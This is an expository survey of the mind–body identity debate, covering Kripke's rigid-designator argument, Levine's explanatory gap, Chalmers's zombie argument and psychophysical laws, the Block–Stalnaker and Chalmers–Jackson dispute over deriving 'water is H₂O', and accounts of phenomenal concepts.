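The early identity theorists took "sensations are brain processes" to be a contingent truth, one that could have been false. They said the same of "lightning is an electric discharge" and "heat is molecular motion". When critics said they could imagine pain in a creature with no brain, these theorists could easily reply that such a creature might have existed but does not.

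The American philosopher Saul Kripke rejected this answer in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), a book of lectures he gave in January 1970 and first published in 1972. He argued that identities of this kind, if true, could not have been false, in physics as much as in the philosophy of mind. Anyone who says that pain is Φ therefore has to say that Φ without pain is impossible, however easy it is to imagine.

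Kim had objected that "pain is Φ" has no more factual content than "pain and Φ always occur together". If Kripke is right, the identity has more content, because it covers what could have happened as well as what does. No experiment can observe a situation that never arises, so the extra content doesn't help a neuroscientist choose between the two claims. But it gives a philosopher a new way to show that the identity is false, by showing that pain and Φ could have occurred separately.

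### Kripke's argument

A *rigid designator* is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented them instead. So "Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is true but might have been false.

Astronomers once called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. We can imagine a world with two different planets in those positions, but Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* that at least one of them would not be Venus. Hesperus could not have been distinct from Phosphorus, because Venus could not have been distinct from itself. Yet nobody could have known that they were the same planet without looking at the sky, so a fact that could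 not have been otherwise may still be one we can learn only by observation.

With that in place, the argument about pain runs as follows.

1. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing, the identity statement that joins them is necessarily true.
2. "Heat" and "molecular motion" are rigid designators, and so are "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation". (Kripke admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres and invited readers to substitute a better term if they needed one.)
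3. So "heat is molecular motion" and "pain is C-fibre stimulation" are both necessary if they are true.
4. Both nevertheless seem contingent. We seem able to imagine heat without molecular motion, and C-fibre stimulation without pain.
5. For heat, we can explain this appearance away. What we really imagine is something other than molecular motion causing the *sensation* of heat. That is possible, but it is not a case of heat without molecular motion.
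6. For pain, we cannot explain the appearance away like this, because how pain feels is pain. If someone feels exactly as if they are in pain, they are in pain.
7. So, unless someone finds another way to explain the appearance, C-fibre stimulation really could occur without pain, and the two are not identical.

Step 5 relies on the difference between heat and how heat feels. Suppose that touching ice gave creatures on another planet the sensation we get from fire. Their ice would still be cold, and their fires would still be hot even if the creatures all died. The sensation is only our means of detecting heat, and with different nerves, something else could have caused it. Pain is different because we don't detect it through a further sensation that it happens to cause.

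Kripke makes the same point by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel that motion as warmth is a second task. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to make creatures with C-fibres and stimulate those fibres. But God would then seem to have to do something more to make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth or as nothing. If so, the stimulation and the pain are two things.

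Kripke also rejects the kind of defence that Lewis based on causal roles. If a brain state is a pain only because of its causal role, then the state that is now someone's pain could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state at all. Kripke finds this self-evidently absurd.

Kripke wrote in a footnote that some of the arguments for the identity theory struck him as highly compelling and that he could not answer them. He denied that rejecting the theory committed him to a separate soul like the one Descartes proposed, and he called the mind–body problem "wide open and extremely confusing".

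The main physicalist objection is that Kripke explains the appearance of contingency wrongly even for heat. Soames argues that nobody identifies heat by first noticing a sensation and then defining heat as its cause. The sensation is how we perceive heat, as a visual experience is how Soames perceives his dog Lilly. To check what "Lilly" refers to, he looks at the dog, and to check what "heat" refers to, he moves closer to the stove. So a person who conceives of heat without molecular motion is conceiving of heat itself as lacking something it could not lack. People can do this because they cannot know without evidence what heat is. An identity theorist can say the same about pain. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* (2022) also rejects Kripke's contrast, on the ground that he does not carefully separate the meanings of the terms in the two identities.

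Soames also doubts that "pain" is rigid. Slightly different fibres might have evolved in humans to detect injury and make us want to avoid it. If pain is whatever inner state plays that role, human pain would then have been something else. But he then imagines people who perceive their injuries as pleasant musical sounds, louder for worse injuries, and who react to them much as we react to pain. He is not confident that these people feel pain, even though the sounds play the same role. He concludes that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive, not that the identity theory is right.

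Soames's reply to the main argument seems to work as a defence, because it shows how a true identity between pain and Φ could look contingent. But it doesn't explain why the identity still looks contingent as we learn more. Once we know how molecular motion expands mercury and passes from hot bodies to cold ones, it is hard to say what we would be imagining if we tried to imagine a gas with the same motion and no heat. But knowing the whole physiology of pain doesn't seem to make it any harder to imagine Φ without pain.

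### Levine's explanatory gap

*Materialism and Qualia* (Levine, 1983) is about that difference. The American philosopher Joseph Levine thought that materialists could reply to Kripke that what we can imagine is no guide to what is possible. He therefore turned the argument about what is possible into one about what we understand. He concluded that even if pain is Φ, the identity leaves an "explanatory gap".

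Before people knew what heat was, they knew it as the thing that we feel as warmth and that makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and some gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how the motion of molecules could do all this. Levine holds that our notion of heat consists entirely of this causal role, so once we understand how molecular motion fills it, there is nothing more to understand about heat. Like Chalmers after him, he treats the feeling of warmth as a separate problem, the same one that pain raises.

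Our concept of pain is also partly causal, and Levine accepts that "pain is the firing of C-fibres" explains how injury leads us to avoid further damage. But the concept also includes how pain feels, and he can find nothing about C-fibres that makes their firing fit this feeling better than another. In his colour example, one physical process goes on in people looking at ripe apples and another in people looking at cucumbers. We can just as easily imagine the cucumber process accompanying the experience of red, so describing the two processes doesn't explain why apples look the way they do.

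Identifying pain with a functional state, as Putnam did, leaves the same gap as identifying it with a brain state. Levine borrows an example from Block, in which the whole population of China is organised so that together they satisfy the functional description of a person in pain. It seems possible that this could happen without there being any pain.

There would be no gap by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard of explanation, because we could deduce Ann's pain from the identity and the state of her C-fibres. Levine grants this and concludes that a stricter standard is necessary. He admits that he still needs an account of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, and rules for deciding when it is wrong to ask for more explanation.

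The admission matters because every explanation stops somewhere. Levine's example is the gravitational constant, G. Two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force of

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

Put in the earth's mass and radius, and a stone dropped near the ground should accelerate at

(6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 5.97 × 10²⁴)/(6.37 × 10⁶)² ≈ 9.8 metres per second squared,

which it does. Physicists get the value of G by measuring it, and not by deriving it from more basic laws. Levine doesn't think that this leaves falling stones unexplained. He then has to say why a materialist may not treat "Φ feels like this" in the same way, as a fact that researchers find and then use.

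Levine offers two considerations, while conceding that he has no really adequate answer without a theory of intelligibility. First, as far as he can tell, only highly organised physical systems are conscious, and a materialist believes that whatever such systems do is intelligible in terms of mechanisms that basic physics can describe. A brute fact is acceptable in the theory of gravity, but it would be odd for a new one to appear at the level of brains. Second, the gap explains why Kripke's intuition is so hard to shake off. John Locke thought that God simply chose to attach our sensations to the particles that cause them and could have attached them differently. Levine comments that as long as two things seem arbitrarily stuck together, "imagination will pry them apart".

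Kripke's first step also implies that an identity theorist cannot say that pain might have been something other than Φ, whereas physicists can say that G might have had another value. The identity theorist therefore has to accept a fact that is both unexplained and necessary. Physicalists usually answer that an identity needs no explanation, since nothing has to connect a thing with itself.

### C-fibres or D-valves

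Levine also argued that the gap limits what correlations can tell us. Suppose researchers have established that humans are in pain when, and only when, their C-fibres fire. They then meet an alien that behaves as we do when it is injured and seems to be like us in every functional respect. Its nervous system is hydraulic, an idea that Levine took from Lewis, and where our C-fibres would fire, its D-valves open. The researchers could hold that pain is the firing of C-fibres. They could also hold that pain is a disjunctive state, the firing of C-fibres *or* the opening of D-valves. The two hypotheses make these predictions:

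| Case | Pain is C-fibre firing | Pain is C-fibre firing or D-valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| A human whose C-fibres are firing | Pain | Pain |
| A human whose C-fibres are not firing | No pain | No pain |
| An alien whose D-valves are open | No pain | Pain |

No human has D-valves, so the hypotheses have the same implications for every human. Scanning another million people would support both equally. They differ only about the alien, and asking it doesn't help, because its open valves would make it say that it is in pain whichever hypothesis is true.

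Physicists could tell whether the radiation in an empty oven has a temperature, because it heats things up and comes into balance with its surroundings, and the concept of temperature requires nothing else. To tell whether an alien feels pain, researchers would need to know which feature of C-fibre firing makes it feel the way it does, so that they could look for the same feature in the alien. Levine argued that without an explanation of the feeling, they don't know how similar to us the alien has to be. If they identify pain with a functional state instead, they still don't know how similar the alien's functional organisation has to be.

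Sydney Shoemaker, a functionalist, had already proposed a way to exclude such disjunctions. He argued that C-fibres alone explain what pain does in humans, so "C-fibres or D-valves" is not a candidate for what human pain is. Levine objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that whatever explains the effects of pain also settles how pain feels. A physicalist could add that we can always attach an "or" to a well-confirmed hypothesis, and that chemists still say water is H₂O, although their samples also fit "H₂O or some liquid not yet found". This is a fair defence of the identity for humans. But it leaves open what to think about the alien, whereas chemists who found the other liquid could analyse it.

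Levine concluded in 1983 that even if some identities between experiences and physical states are true, we cannot find out exactly which. But ten years later, in a passage quoted in Polcyn's *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap* (2005), he says that we would endorse an identity precisely because the physical property explains the "behavior" of the experience. Polcyn argues that if a physical property Φ produces all the effects we attribute to pain, we are justified in believing that pain is Φ, but we may still not understand why Φ should feel like pain, or like anything.

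### Chalmers's zombies

Levine thought that the gap was compatible with materialism. Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* that it is not. His best-known argument uses zombies, which in philosophy are exact physical duplicates of conscious people that have no experience. A person's zombie twin pulls its foot away and says "my toe hurts", since the same neurons fire in the same order, but there is nothing it is like to be the twin. Chalmers doesn't believe that there are any zombies. He claims only that the idea contains no contradiction, and argues:

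1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. It is logically possible for a world to be physically identical to ours and yet lack the facts about consciousness that hold in ours.
3. So the facts about consciousness are further facts, over and above the physical ones.
4. So materialism is false.

Chalmers's argument works equally well if the inhabitants of a physically identical world have different experiences from ours or none at all. He contrasts consciousness with liquidity. If we copied a glass of water molecule by molecule, motions included, the copy would have to be liquid, because there is nothing more to being liquid than what the molecules are doing. He thinks the physical facts fix almost everything else in this way.

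Chalmers adopts Kripke's picture of a God who still has work to do after creating the physical world, but he avoids questions of identity almost entirely. Descartes argued that his mind was distinct from his body because he could imagine one without the other. The standard reply is that someone can imagine the morning star without the evening star, even though they are the same planet. Chalmers asks instead whether the physical facts settle all the facts, and he thinks the reply to Descartes doesn't apply to this question.

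Materialists can reject the second premise or the step after it. Dennett and others whom Chalmers calls type-A materialists think that functions are all there is to explain, so they deny that zombies make sense. The main physicalist objection comes from type-B materialists, who accept that we can conceive of zombies and that nobody could deduce experience from physics. They maintain that the physical facts still make experience necessary, just as "water is H₂O" is necessary although nobody could have deduced it.

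Chalmers answers that in Kripke's cases we imagine a possible world and misdescribe it. When we imagine that water is not H₂O, we imagine a world in which some other substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and falls as rain, and our only mistake is to call XYZ "water". If the zombie world were the same sort of case, it too would be possible, even if we had misdescribed it, and a physical duplicate of our world would still lack something that ours has.

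In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, a later reply to critics, Chalmers says that type-B materialists therefore need "strong necessities", truths that hold in every possible world but that no reasoning could reveal, even from a full description of the actual world. He argues that there are no plausible examples. David Papineau thinks they are very common. For instance, his father is necessarily Owen Papineau, since nobody with another father would have been him, yet nobody could discover by reflection that Owen is his father. Chalmers replies that reflection does reveal that *if* Owen is his father, he could not have had another, and that observation supplies only the ordinary fact that Owen is his father. A materialist would have to say that reflection reveals no such conditional for pain, which makes the necessity unlike those Kripke described.

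No discovery about the brain would bear on this exchange. Chalmers agrees with his opponents that, under our world's laws, a physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious. They disagree about whether such a duplicate could lack consciousness under different laws. Chalmers's position also shares epiphenomenalism's difficulty with reports, since zombies would say everything we say about experience. He concedes that this is counterintuitive but finds no strong argument against it.

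### Laws built from correlations

If physics doesn't settle the facts about experience, something else has to connect physical facts to experience. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, starts from the widely accepted view that experience depends lawfully on physical properties. He hopes for psychophysical laws that would let us infer which experiences a system has from the physical facts about it.

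Chalmers recommends using the method scientists use elsewhere to find the laws that connect physical processes to experience. Each of us knows what our own experiences are like, and we can learn which physical processes accompany them. We then look for regularities and infer the simplest laws that would produce those regularities. Chalmers expects the first laws to be rough and high-level, like the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists had before they could explain them by the statistics of molecules. He hopes the final set will be short enough to print on a T-shirt.

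Many strange theories fit the same data, such as the theory that only one person is conscious, or that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. Since observation cannot rule these out, Chalmers rejects them as arbitrary, comparing them with the theory that the world began fifty years ago complete with fossils and memories. Smart had also appealed to simplicity, using a similar comparison, Gosse's theory that the world was created with fossils already in it, to argue against laws linking brains with non-physical experiences.

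Chalmers's first proposed law, *structural coherence*, is that consciousness and awareness always occur together and have the same structure. He uses "awareness" to mean a functional state in which information is directly available for controlling behaviour and for verbal report. If one pain feels sharper than another, or seems to be in the toe rather than the knee, the information that guides what the person does and says must differ correspondingly, or the person could not report the difference. If researchers assume this law, explaining how the brain represents these differences also explains the structure of the experience.

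The law doesn't cover everything about experience, since two people's colour experiences could be systematically swapped while all the similarities and differences between colours stayed the same. Chalmers thinks studying how a bat's brain uses information could teach us a good deal about the structure of its experience, but not what its experiences are like in themselves.

Chalmers also argues that researchers already rely on principles like this one, usually without saying so, because no instrument measures experience directly. Crick and Koch could connect oscillations in the cortex with consciousness only because they had reason to connect the oscillations with what people notice and report. A researcher therefore needs a bridging principle before the experiment begins, and the experiment cannot refute it. Chalmers recommends stating the principle openly and defending it by reflection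 on one's own case and by general plausibility. He takes the same approach to the assumption that people's reports about their experiences are mostly accurate, which we cannot prove but which a theory of consciousness needs to get started. This assumption is harder for Chalmers to justify than for an identity theorist, who can say that the pain itself causes the report, because on his view only the law guarantees that the report is true.

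The second proposed law, *organisational invariance*, concerns a system's functional organisation, which is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Chalmers claims that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious being, matched in enough detail to determine everything the being can do, has exactly the same kind of experience. The system could be made of neurons, silicon chips or, in his example, beer cans and ping-pong balls.

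Chalmers supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, surgeons replace the neurons of someone looking at a bright red object with chips, one at a time, and each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. If the all-silicon person at the end had no experience, then experience would either vanish abruptly when one particular neuron was replaced or fade along the way. If it faded, the person would at some point see only pale pink but sincerely insist that it was bright red, with no fault in their reasoning or attention. In the second, surgeons install a silicon copy of part of the brain alongside the original, with a switch between them. If the copy produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the person saw, but they would never notice. Chalmers thinks that both outcomes are logically possible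 but too implausible to accept as what would happen in our world.

Under the two laws, Levine's alien is conscious of something if its D-valves make information about damage available for control and report, and it feels what we feel if they reproduce the fine-grained organisation of our nerves. Chalmers considers the alternative that awareness produces experience only when some further factor, such as human biology, is present. All our evidence is compatible with that, but it is also compatible with a law that applies only to Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star, and he finds all these restrictions equally arbitrary. Levine had asked what evidence could settle whether pain should be identified with C-fibres alone or with C-fibres or D-valves. Chalmers in effect replies that we should prefer a simpler law that doesn't mention either.

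Chalmers, one of the best-known critics of physical explanations of consciousness, does not object to predicting experience from brain states. *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* lists finding the neural correlates of consciousness as one of that science's tasks, with the eventual aim of inferring the principles that connect consciousness with physical processes. *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness* allows that the connection might be "a correlation or even an identity", which investigation would have to reveal. But Chalmers denies that systematic correlations, however reliable, reduce experience to something physical. The psychophysical laws are stated in terms of experience, so they cannot explain why there is any.

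Physicalists object that Chalmers stops at a law when he should go on to an identity. He infers a universal law from regularities in his own case because that is the simplest hypothesis, but an identity theorist can reply that one state is simpler than two states and a law. Chalmers acknowledges that reductive functionalists could accept his arguments for organisational invariance and add that having the right organisation is all there is to having the experience. The correlations would be the same on either view. He rejects the identity because of the zombie argument, so whether simplicity can justify moving from the law to an identity depends on whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible.

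## Do identities need explaining? (1993–2007)

Levine and Chalmers both thought that someone who says "pain is Φ" still has to explain why Φ feels the way pain does. In the 1990s several physicalists replied that identities don't need explaining. David Papineau argued this in *Physicalism, Consciousness, and the Antipathetic Fallacy* (1993), as did Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). The usual example is Mark Twain, the pen name of Samuel Clemens. We can ask why Clemens used a pen name. We can also ask how anyone knows that he was Twain, and a biographer could answer with letters and contracts. But once we know that they were the same man, it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens.

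Papineau (2011), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, thinks identities don't need explaining because, if Kripke is right, a true identity could not have been false, and facts of this kind don't call for explanation. But some facts that could not have been false do have explanations. Euclid's proof, for example, explains why there are infinitely many prime numbers. The Twain case is more convincing because Twain and Clemens are one man, so nothing has to connect them.

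If pain is like this, neuroscientists need evidence that pain is Φ, but they don't need to explain why it is. Papineau thinks this evidence could be ordinary, such as finding that pain and Φ occur together or that Φ has the same causes and effects as pain. He also argues, much as Lewis does, that pain must be physical because it has physical effects, even if nobody yet knows which physical state it is.

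### Can anyone deduce that water is H₂O?

Chalmers argues that nobody is puzzled by "water is H₂O" because someone who knew enough about the behaviour of H₂O could work out that it is water. In his view, nobody could work out from physiology that Φ hurts. Block and Stalnaker rejected this contrast, arguing that people can't deduce that water is H₂O either.

Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, sets out the deduction that they dispute:

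1. H₂O is the waterish stuff around here.
2. If H₂O is the waterish stuff around here, then water is H₂O.
3. So water is H₂O.

"Waterish" is shorthand for being a clear, drinkable liquid that fills rivers and lakes, and so on. Physics and chemistry can do a great deal to establish the first line. For instance, water expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes, and H₂O does this because its molecules form an open lattice in ice. The dispute is about the second line. Chalmers and the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson think anyone who has the concept of water knows something like it without needing evidence.

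Block and Stalnaker reply that more than one thing could fill the same role. Suppose a non-physical "ghost heat" also did everything molecular motion does, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer and warming our hands. The truths of microphysics would be the same, but there would be two sorts of heat, and "heat is molecular motion" would be false. We reject ghost heat because it is a needless complication, though neither physics nor the meaning of "heat" rules it out.

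Similarly, the rivers and lakes might have turned out to contain several waterish substances. Block and Stalnaker don't think that knowing English would always tell us which of them to call water. We would have to consider which choice was simplest and which disturbed our other beliefs least. Scientists faced such a choice when they discovered that jade is two different minerals, and they decided that there are two sorts of jade.

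If this is right, we accept "water is H₂O" because of evidence and a preference for simple hypotheses, and a materialist can accept "pain is Φ" on the same grounds. Our inability to derive the pain identity would then not set it apart from the water identity.

### What Chalmers and Jackson put in the base

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, agree that microphysics alone doesn't imply that water is H₂O. They start from a larger base, which they call PQTI after its four parts:

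- **P** contains the physical truths: where every fundamental entity is, what properties it has, and which laws it obeys.
- **Q** contains the phenomenal truths: what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment, along with any basic laws that govern experience.
- **T** is a "that's all" statement. It rules out anything beyond what P and Q require, such as angels.
- **I** is a "you are here" marker, which tells a reader of the other truths which person they are and what time it is.

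Let M be any ordinary truth about the natural world, such as "water covers much of this planet". Chalmers and Jackson's claim is that the conditional

PQTI → M

is knowable by reasoning alone. We need evidence to find out whether PQTI is true, and no human being could hold all of it in mind. But a reasoner without our limits of memory and attention could see, without any further evidence, that *if* PQTI is true then so is M.

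Chalmers and Jackson deny philosophers' long-held assumption that such reasoning would need a definition of water in terms of particles. They use Edmund Gettier's famous example, in which Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most readers judge that he doesn't *know* it. They can judge this from the story, although forty years of attempts to define knowledge had produced no definition that philosophers generally accepted.

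The reasoning about water has two stages. First, the positions, masses and motions of particles determine the shapes, densities and movements of larger bodies, because this is only a change of scale. Together with Q, they also determine how those bodies look and feel to people. Second, someone who knows what every body is made of, how it behaves, how it appears and where it is can tell which bodies are water. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a machine that stores all this information and lets its user explore any part of the world in virtual reality. A user who had the concept of water but no other evidence could find the oceans and see that they contain H₂O.

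Chalmers and Jackson can answer Block and Stalnaker's examples with the larger base, PQTI. The T rules out ghost heat. The I deals with the case of a woman who reads a microphysical account of boiling but can't tell whether it describes the stuff in her own kettle or a similar liquid elsewhere. We can also tell now, by thinking about the case, that if two substances filled the lakes in equal amounts, we would say there were two sorts of water. This is the ability Chalmers and Jackson say we have. They accept that scientists rely on simplicity, but only to find out what the world is like. Given PQTI, they think, we have no choices left to make on grounds of simplicity, except where a word was vague to begin with.

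Block and Stalnaker had anticipated part of this. They argued that armchair judgements about imaginary cases depend on evidence, because people who make them have absorbed a lot of science, including the belief that nature is fairly simple. Chalmers and Jackson argue that we can still judge what would count as water in a world described as not simple. The belief that nature is simple is false of that world, so it can't justify the judgement. If a world is simple, the description itself would show that.

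Later philosophers have disagreed about which side was right. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Block and Stalnaker overstate their case. If H₂O is the only thing we have found that fits the role, someone might consistently suspect that another candidate will turn up, in which case "water" would not refer determinately to H₂O. But that is weaker than saying that H₂O fills the role and water is something else. Polger thinks Block and Stalnaker's objection stands. Nobody has completely reduced water to physics, and he argues that Chalmers and Jackson have described at most one way to do it. They would still have to show that no other kind of reductive explanation is good enough. Schaffer argues in *The Ground Between the Gaps* that the explanation of consciousness is no less transparent than other explanations. He thinks it only needs different metaphysical principles to bridge the gap.

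Polger's point about the burden of proof seems fair. But Chalmers and Jackson themselves emphasise that the base from which they derive water already includes experience (Q), because we recognise water partly by how it looks and feels. They say that science explains water "modulo" consciousness, leaving the experiences aside. So even if the derivation succeeds, it doesn't derive experience from particles.

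T also helps less in the case of pain. If we listed only the physical truths and added "that's all", we would rule out non-physical pain as firmly as ghost heat. But a dualist would say the list was incomplete, because we all know from our own case that there is pain. We don't know of ghost heat in this way. A materialist who appeals to simplicity is in effect recommending the shorter list, but the dispute is about whether that list leaves anything out.

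### An identity that does the work of a law

Chalmers and Jackson consider what sort of explanation "pain is Φ" would give if materialists accepted it even though nobody could derive it. They compare three possibilities.

On one view, the truths about pain follow from the physical truths by reasoning alone, perhaps because "pain" just means a state with a certain causal role. Lewis and Dennett hold this view. Pain would then be reductively explained, as water is, and nothing about it would be left to explain.

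Another possibility is that dualism is true and that basic psychophysical laws of the kind Chalmers proposed connect brain states with experiences. We could then explain why Ann is in pain from her brain state and one of these laws. Chalmers and Jackson don't count this as a reductive explanation, because the law is *epistemically primitive*. Nothing more basic implies it, so we have to accept it as it stands.

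The remaining possibility is the one Block and Stalnaker favour. Researchers observe regularities between brain states and experiences, and infer that the two are identical. Chalmers and Jackson doubt that such an identity is possible but suppose for the sake of argument that it is. The explanations of Ann's pain would then be:

| | With a law | With an underived identity |
|---|---|---|
| From physiology | Ann's brain is in state Φ | Ann's brain is in state Φ |
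| From observed regularities | Wherever Φ occurs, pain accompanies it | Pain is Φ |
| Conclusion | Ann is in pain | Ann is in pain |

In both columns, physiology supplies only the top line. In each case, researchers would infer the line below it because it makes sense of the same observations, and they couldn't deduce it from anything more basic. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that such an identity plays exactly the same explanatory role as a law. The identity means there is one state instead of two, but the explanation has the same structure as the dualist's, and the gap "might be bridged, but it would not be closed".

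Block and Stalnaker would say that this ignores the difference between laws and identities, since we can ask why a law holds but not why a thing is itself. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the slogan that identities need no explanation confuses two issues. They agree that nothing makes a thing identical with itself, but argue that we can usually deduce, from truths that don't mention the identity, that two descriptions pick out the same thing. Philosophers also went on to debate whether an identity explains a correlation at all.

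Chalmers and Jackson apply this to Twain. Someone who knew all the relevant physical, mental and social facts would know that a man whose parents called him Samuel Clemens published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that his doings led to our present use of both names. That person could deduce that Twain was Clemens. Someone who accepted all of this but denied that Mark Twain had ever existed would be disagreeing about how to use a name. Chalmers and Jackson grant that "Why is water H₂O?" sounds odd, but think this is because we expect a causal answer, as we would to "Why did Twain live in Missouri?".

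This is a good answer on Twain, but a materialist could try the same deduction on pain. Suppose that Φ is what leads people to use the word "pain", just as one man's actions led us to use the names "Twain" and "Clemens". If it followed that pain is Φ, the identity would be derivable. Chalmers would reply that it doesn't follow, because "Mark Twain" names whoever's actions led us to use the name, and the word "pain" doesn't work that way. He thinks that after learning which brain state makes us judge that we are seeing red, we still regard the nature of the experience as an open question. The Twain example therefore settles nothing about pain until we know whether our concept of pain works like a name of this kind, which is what the two sides disagree about.

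Chalmers and Jackson go further in a footnote, suggesting one could plausibly argue that scientists need some warrant for believing that a derivation is possible before they can accept an identity. Without that warrant, scientists "will only be warranted in accepting correlation, not identity". If that were true, it would be a strong form of the correlation objection that applied to pain but not to light.

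The history of light fits the footnote quite well, since physicists could derive most of what light does from Maxwell's equations. Water fits less well. Chemists had largely settled on the formula H₂O by the 1860s, some sixty years before quantum mechanics provided a serious way to calculate a liquid's properties from its molecules. They relied on experiments showing that burning hydrogen in oxygen makes water, and that an electric current splits water into the two gases, with twice as much hydrogen as oxygen by volume. These experiments seem to justify the identity whether or not a chemist believed anyone could deduce that water is wet. Chalmers and Jackson could say that chemists had tacit grounds for expecting a derivation, but it is hard to see how that expectation helped justify the identity.

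Papineau rejects the requirement too. He says H₂O's expanding on freezing, just as water does, is good evidence that it is water, even though the concept of water surely includes nothing about freezing. He also doesn't see what a derived identity would let us explain that an identity accepted on ordinary evidence would not. Given that pain is Φ, that injury causes Φ, and that Φ makes people withdraw from whatever is hurting them, we can explain why pain has these causes and effects. The explanation is the same whether we deduced the identity or inferred it from experiments.

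Chalmers and Jackson can agree with this and still say that something is missing. They want to explain why there is pain given only the physical facts, and that explanation would need the identity as an extra premise. Papineau thinks that anyone who truly believed the identity would not feel that anything was missing.

### Papineau's intuition of dualism

According to Papineau, the gap seems to be there because we can't stop thinking as dualists. If we think of pain as something over and above Φ, we naturally want to know why Φ produces pain and not an itch. He thinks materialists do this too. They often say that brain processes "generate" or "give rise to" experience, as if the two were distinct, like fire and smoke, and not identical, like H₂O and water.

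His other evidence is how materialists react to the idea of zombies. The Roman orator Cicero was also known as Tully, and it makes no sense to suppose that Cicero might have existed without Tully. A materialist ought to find Φ without pain just as absurd. Yet even materialists find zombies possible at first sight, and have to remind themselves that their theory rules zombies out. Papineau infers that they don't fully believe the theory.

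He denies that this widespread intuition counts in favour of dualism. If every physical effect has a physical cause, as most dualists now accept, then non-physical feelings have no influence on what anybody says or believes, and people would be just as inclined to believe in dualism if it were false. He expects the intuition to persist even among convinced materialists, much as we still feel the ground is at rest when we know the earth is moving.

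The argument about evidence works against a dualist who cites the popularity of the intuition, but a dualist can cite other evidence. Chalmers's evidence is supposed to be experience itself, along with the failure of every attempt to derive it. Papineau also disagrees with Levine about the gap. Levine thought we resist the identity because it leaves something unexplained, while Papineau thinks our resistance makes it seem to leave something unexplained. We could test these views by checking whether other identities that nobody can derive also puzzle us. Papineau suggests "today is Tuesday", which can't be deduced from physics and doesn't puzzle anyone. But Chalmers and Jackson include the date, through a "you are here" marker, in the base from which other facts are to be derived. Ordinary examples don't provide a neutral test because the two sides disagree about what the base should include.

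### Phenomenal concepts

Materialists still have to explain why we resist identifying pain with Φ but not water with H₂O. Many of them look for the answer in our concepts, saying that we have two very different ways of thinking about one state. We can think of it as a neuroscientist would, in terms of its place in the brain and its causes and effects. We can also think of it as *this* feeling, using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept, which we normally acquire by having the experience.

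Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A hiker may learn to recognise a certain kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. If a botanist gives her its Latin name and a description, she will not be able to deduce that it is her cactus. She recognises the plant by the way it looks, but Loar thought that we recognise pain by the feeling itself, with no intermediary. We therefore could not tell from our concept of pain that it and "Φ" refer to the same state.

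In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. We can talk about a word by putting it between quotation marks. Papineau suggested that we think about an experience in the same way, by using a mental term of the form "the experience: —" and filling the blank with the experience itself or an imagined version of it.

This suggests how the intuition of dualism might arise. When we think "the experience of seeing red is activity in visual area V4", the first half of the thought may bring to mind an image of something red, but the second half doesn't. We then feel that the description of the brain leaves out the experience. Papineau calls this the antipathetic fallacy. It is a fallacy because a phrase such as "a severe toothache" can refer to an experience without producing one.

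Pär Sundström objected in 2008 that the same mistake should occur with "the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience", but hardly anyone feels that those must be two things. Papineau suggested that we may picture red while thinking of John's experience, and said the matter needed empirical study. He has since become open to other explanations.

### Chalmers's dilemma

If physicalists could explain in physical terms why we have phenomenal concepts, and show that creatures with such concepts are bound to find an explanatory gap, they would have explained the gap without explaining experience in physical terms. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls this perhaps their most attractive option, but argues that it can't work.

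Chalmers's argument uses a story Jackson told against physicalism. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. (Jackson later defended physicalism against his own story, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*.) Zombie Mary is an imagined counterpart who is physically just like Mary but has no conscious experience. When she leaves the room, she becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and she may think "I am in *this* state now". But Chalmers argues that there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she does not learn what it is like.

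Let C be whatever a materialist says is special about phenomenal concepts. We can then ask whether a physical duplicate of us that lacks C is conceivable.

- If it is conceivable, the physical facts don't explain why we have C, for the same reason that they don't explain why we have experience. The gap has only moved from experience to our concepts of it.
- If it is not conceivable, then Zombie Mary has C as well. Since she doesn't gain the knowledge that Mary gains, C can't be what explains Mary's knowledge.

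Chalmers applies this to the quotation account. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can insert one of its own internal states, N, into a mental term of the form "that state: N". The system could keep track of when it is in N. But if the engineer replaced N with a different state, M, that did the same job, nothing the system knew would change. It would not know what N is like in itself. The account fits Mary better if it says from the start that the quoted state is conscious, but then it assumes what the materialist hoped to explain.

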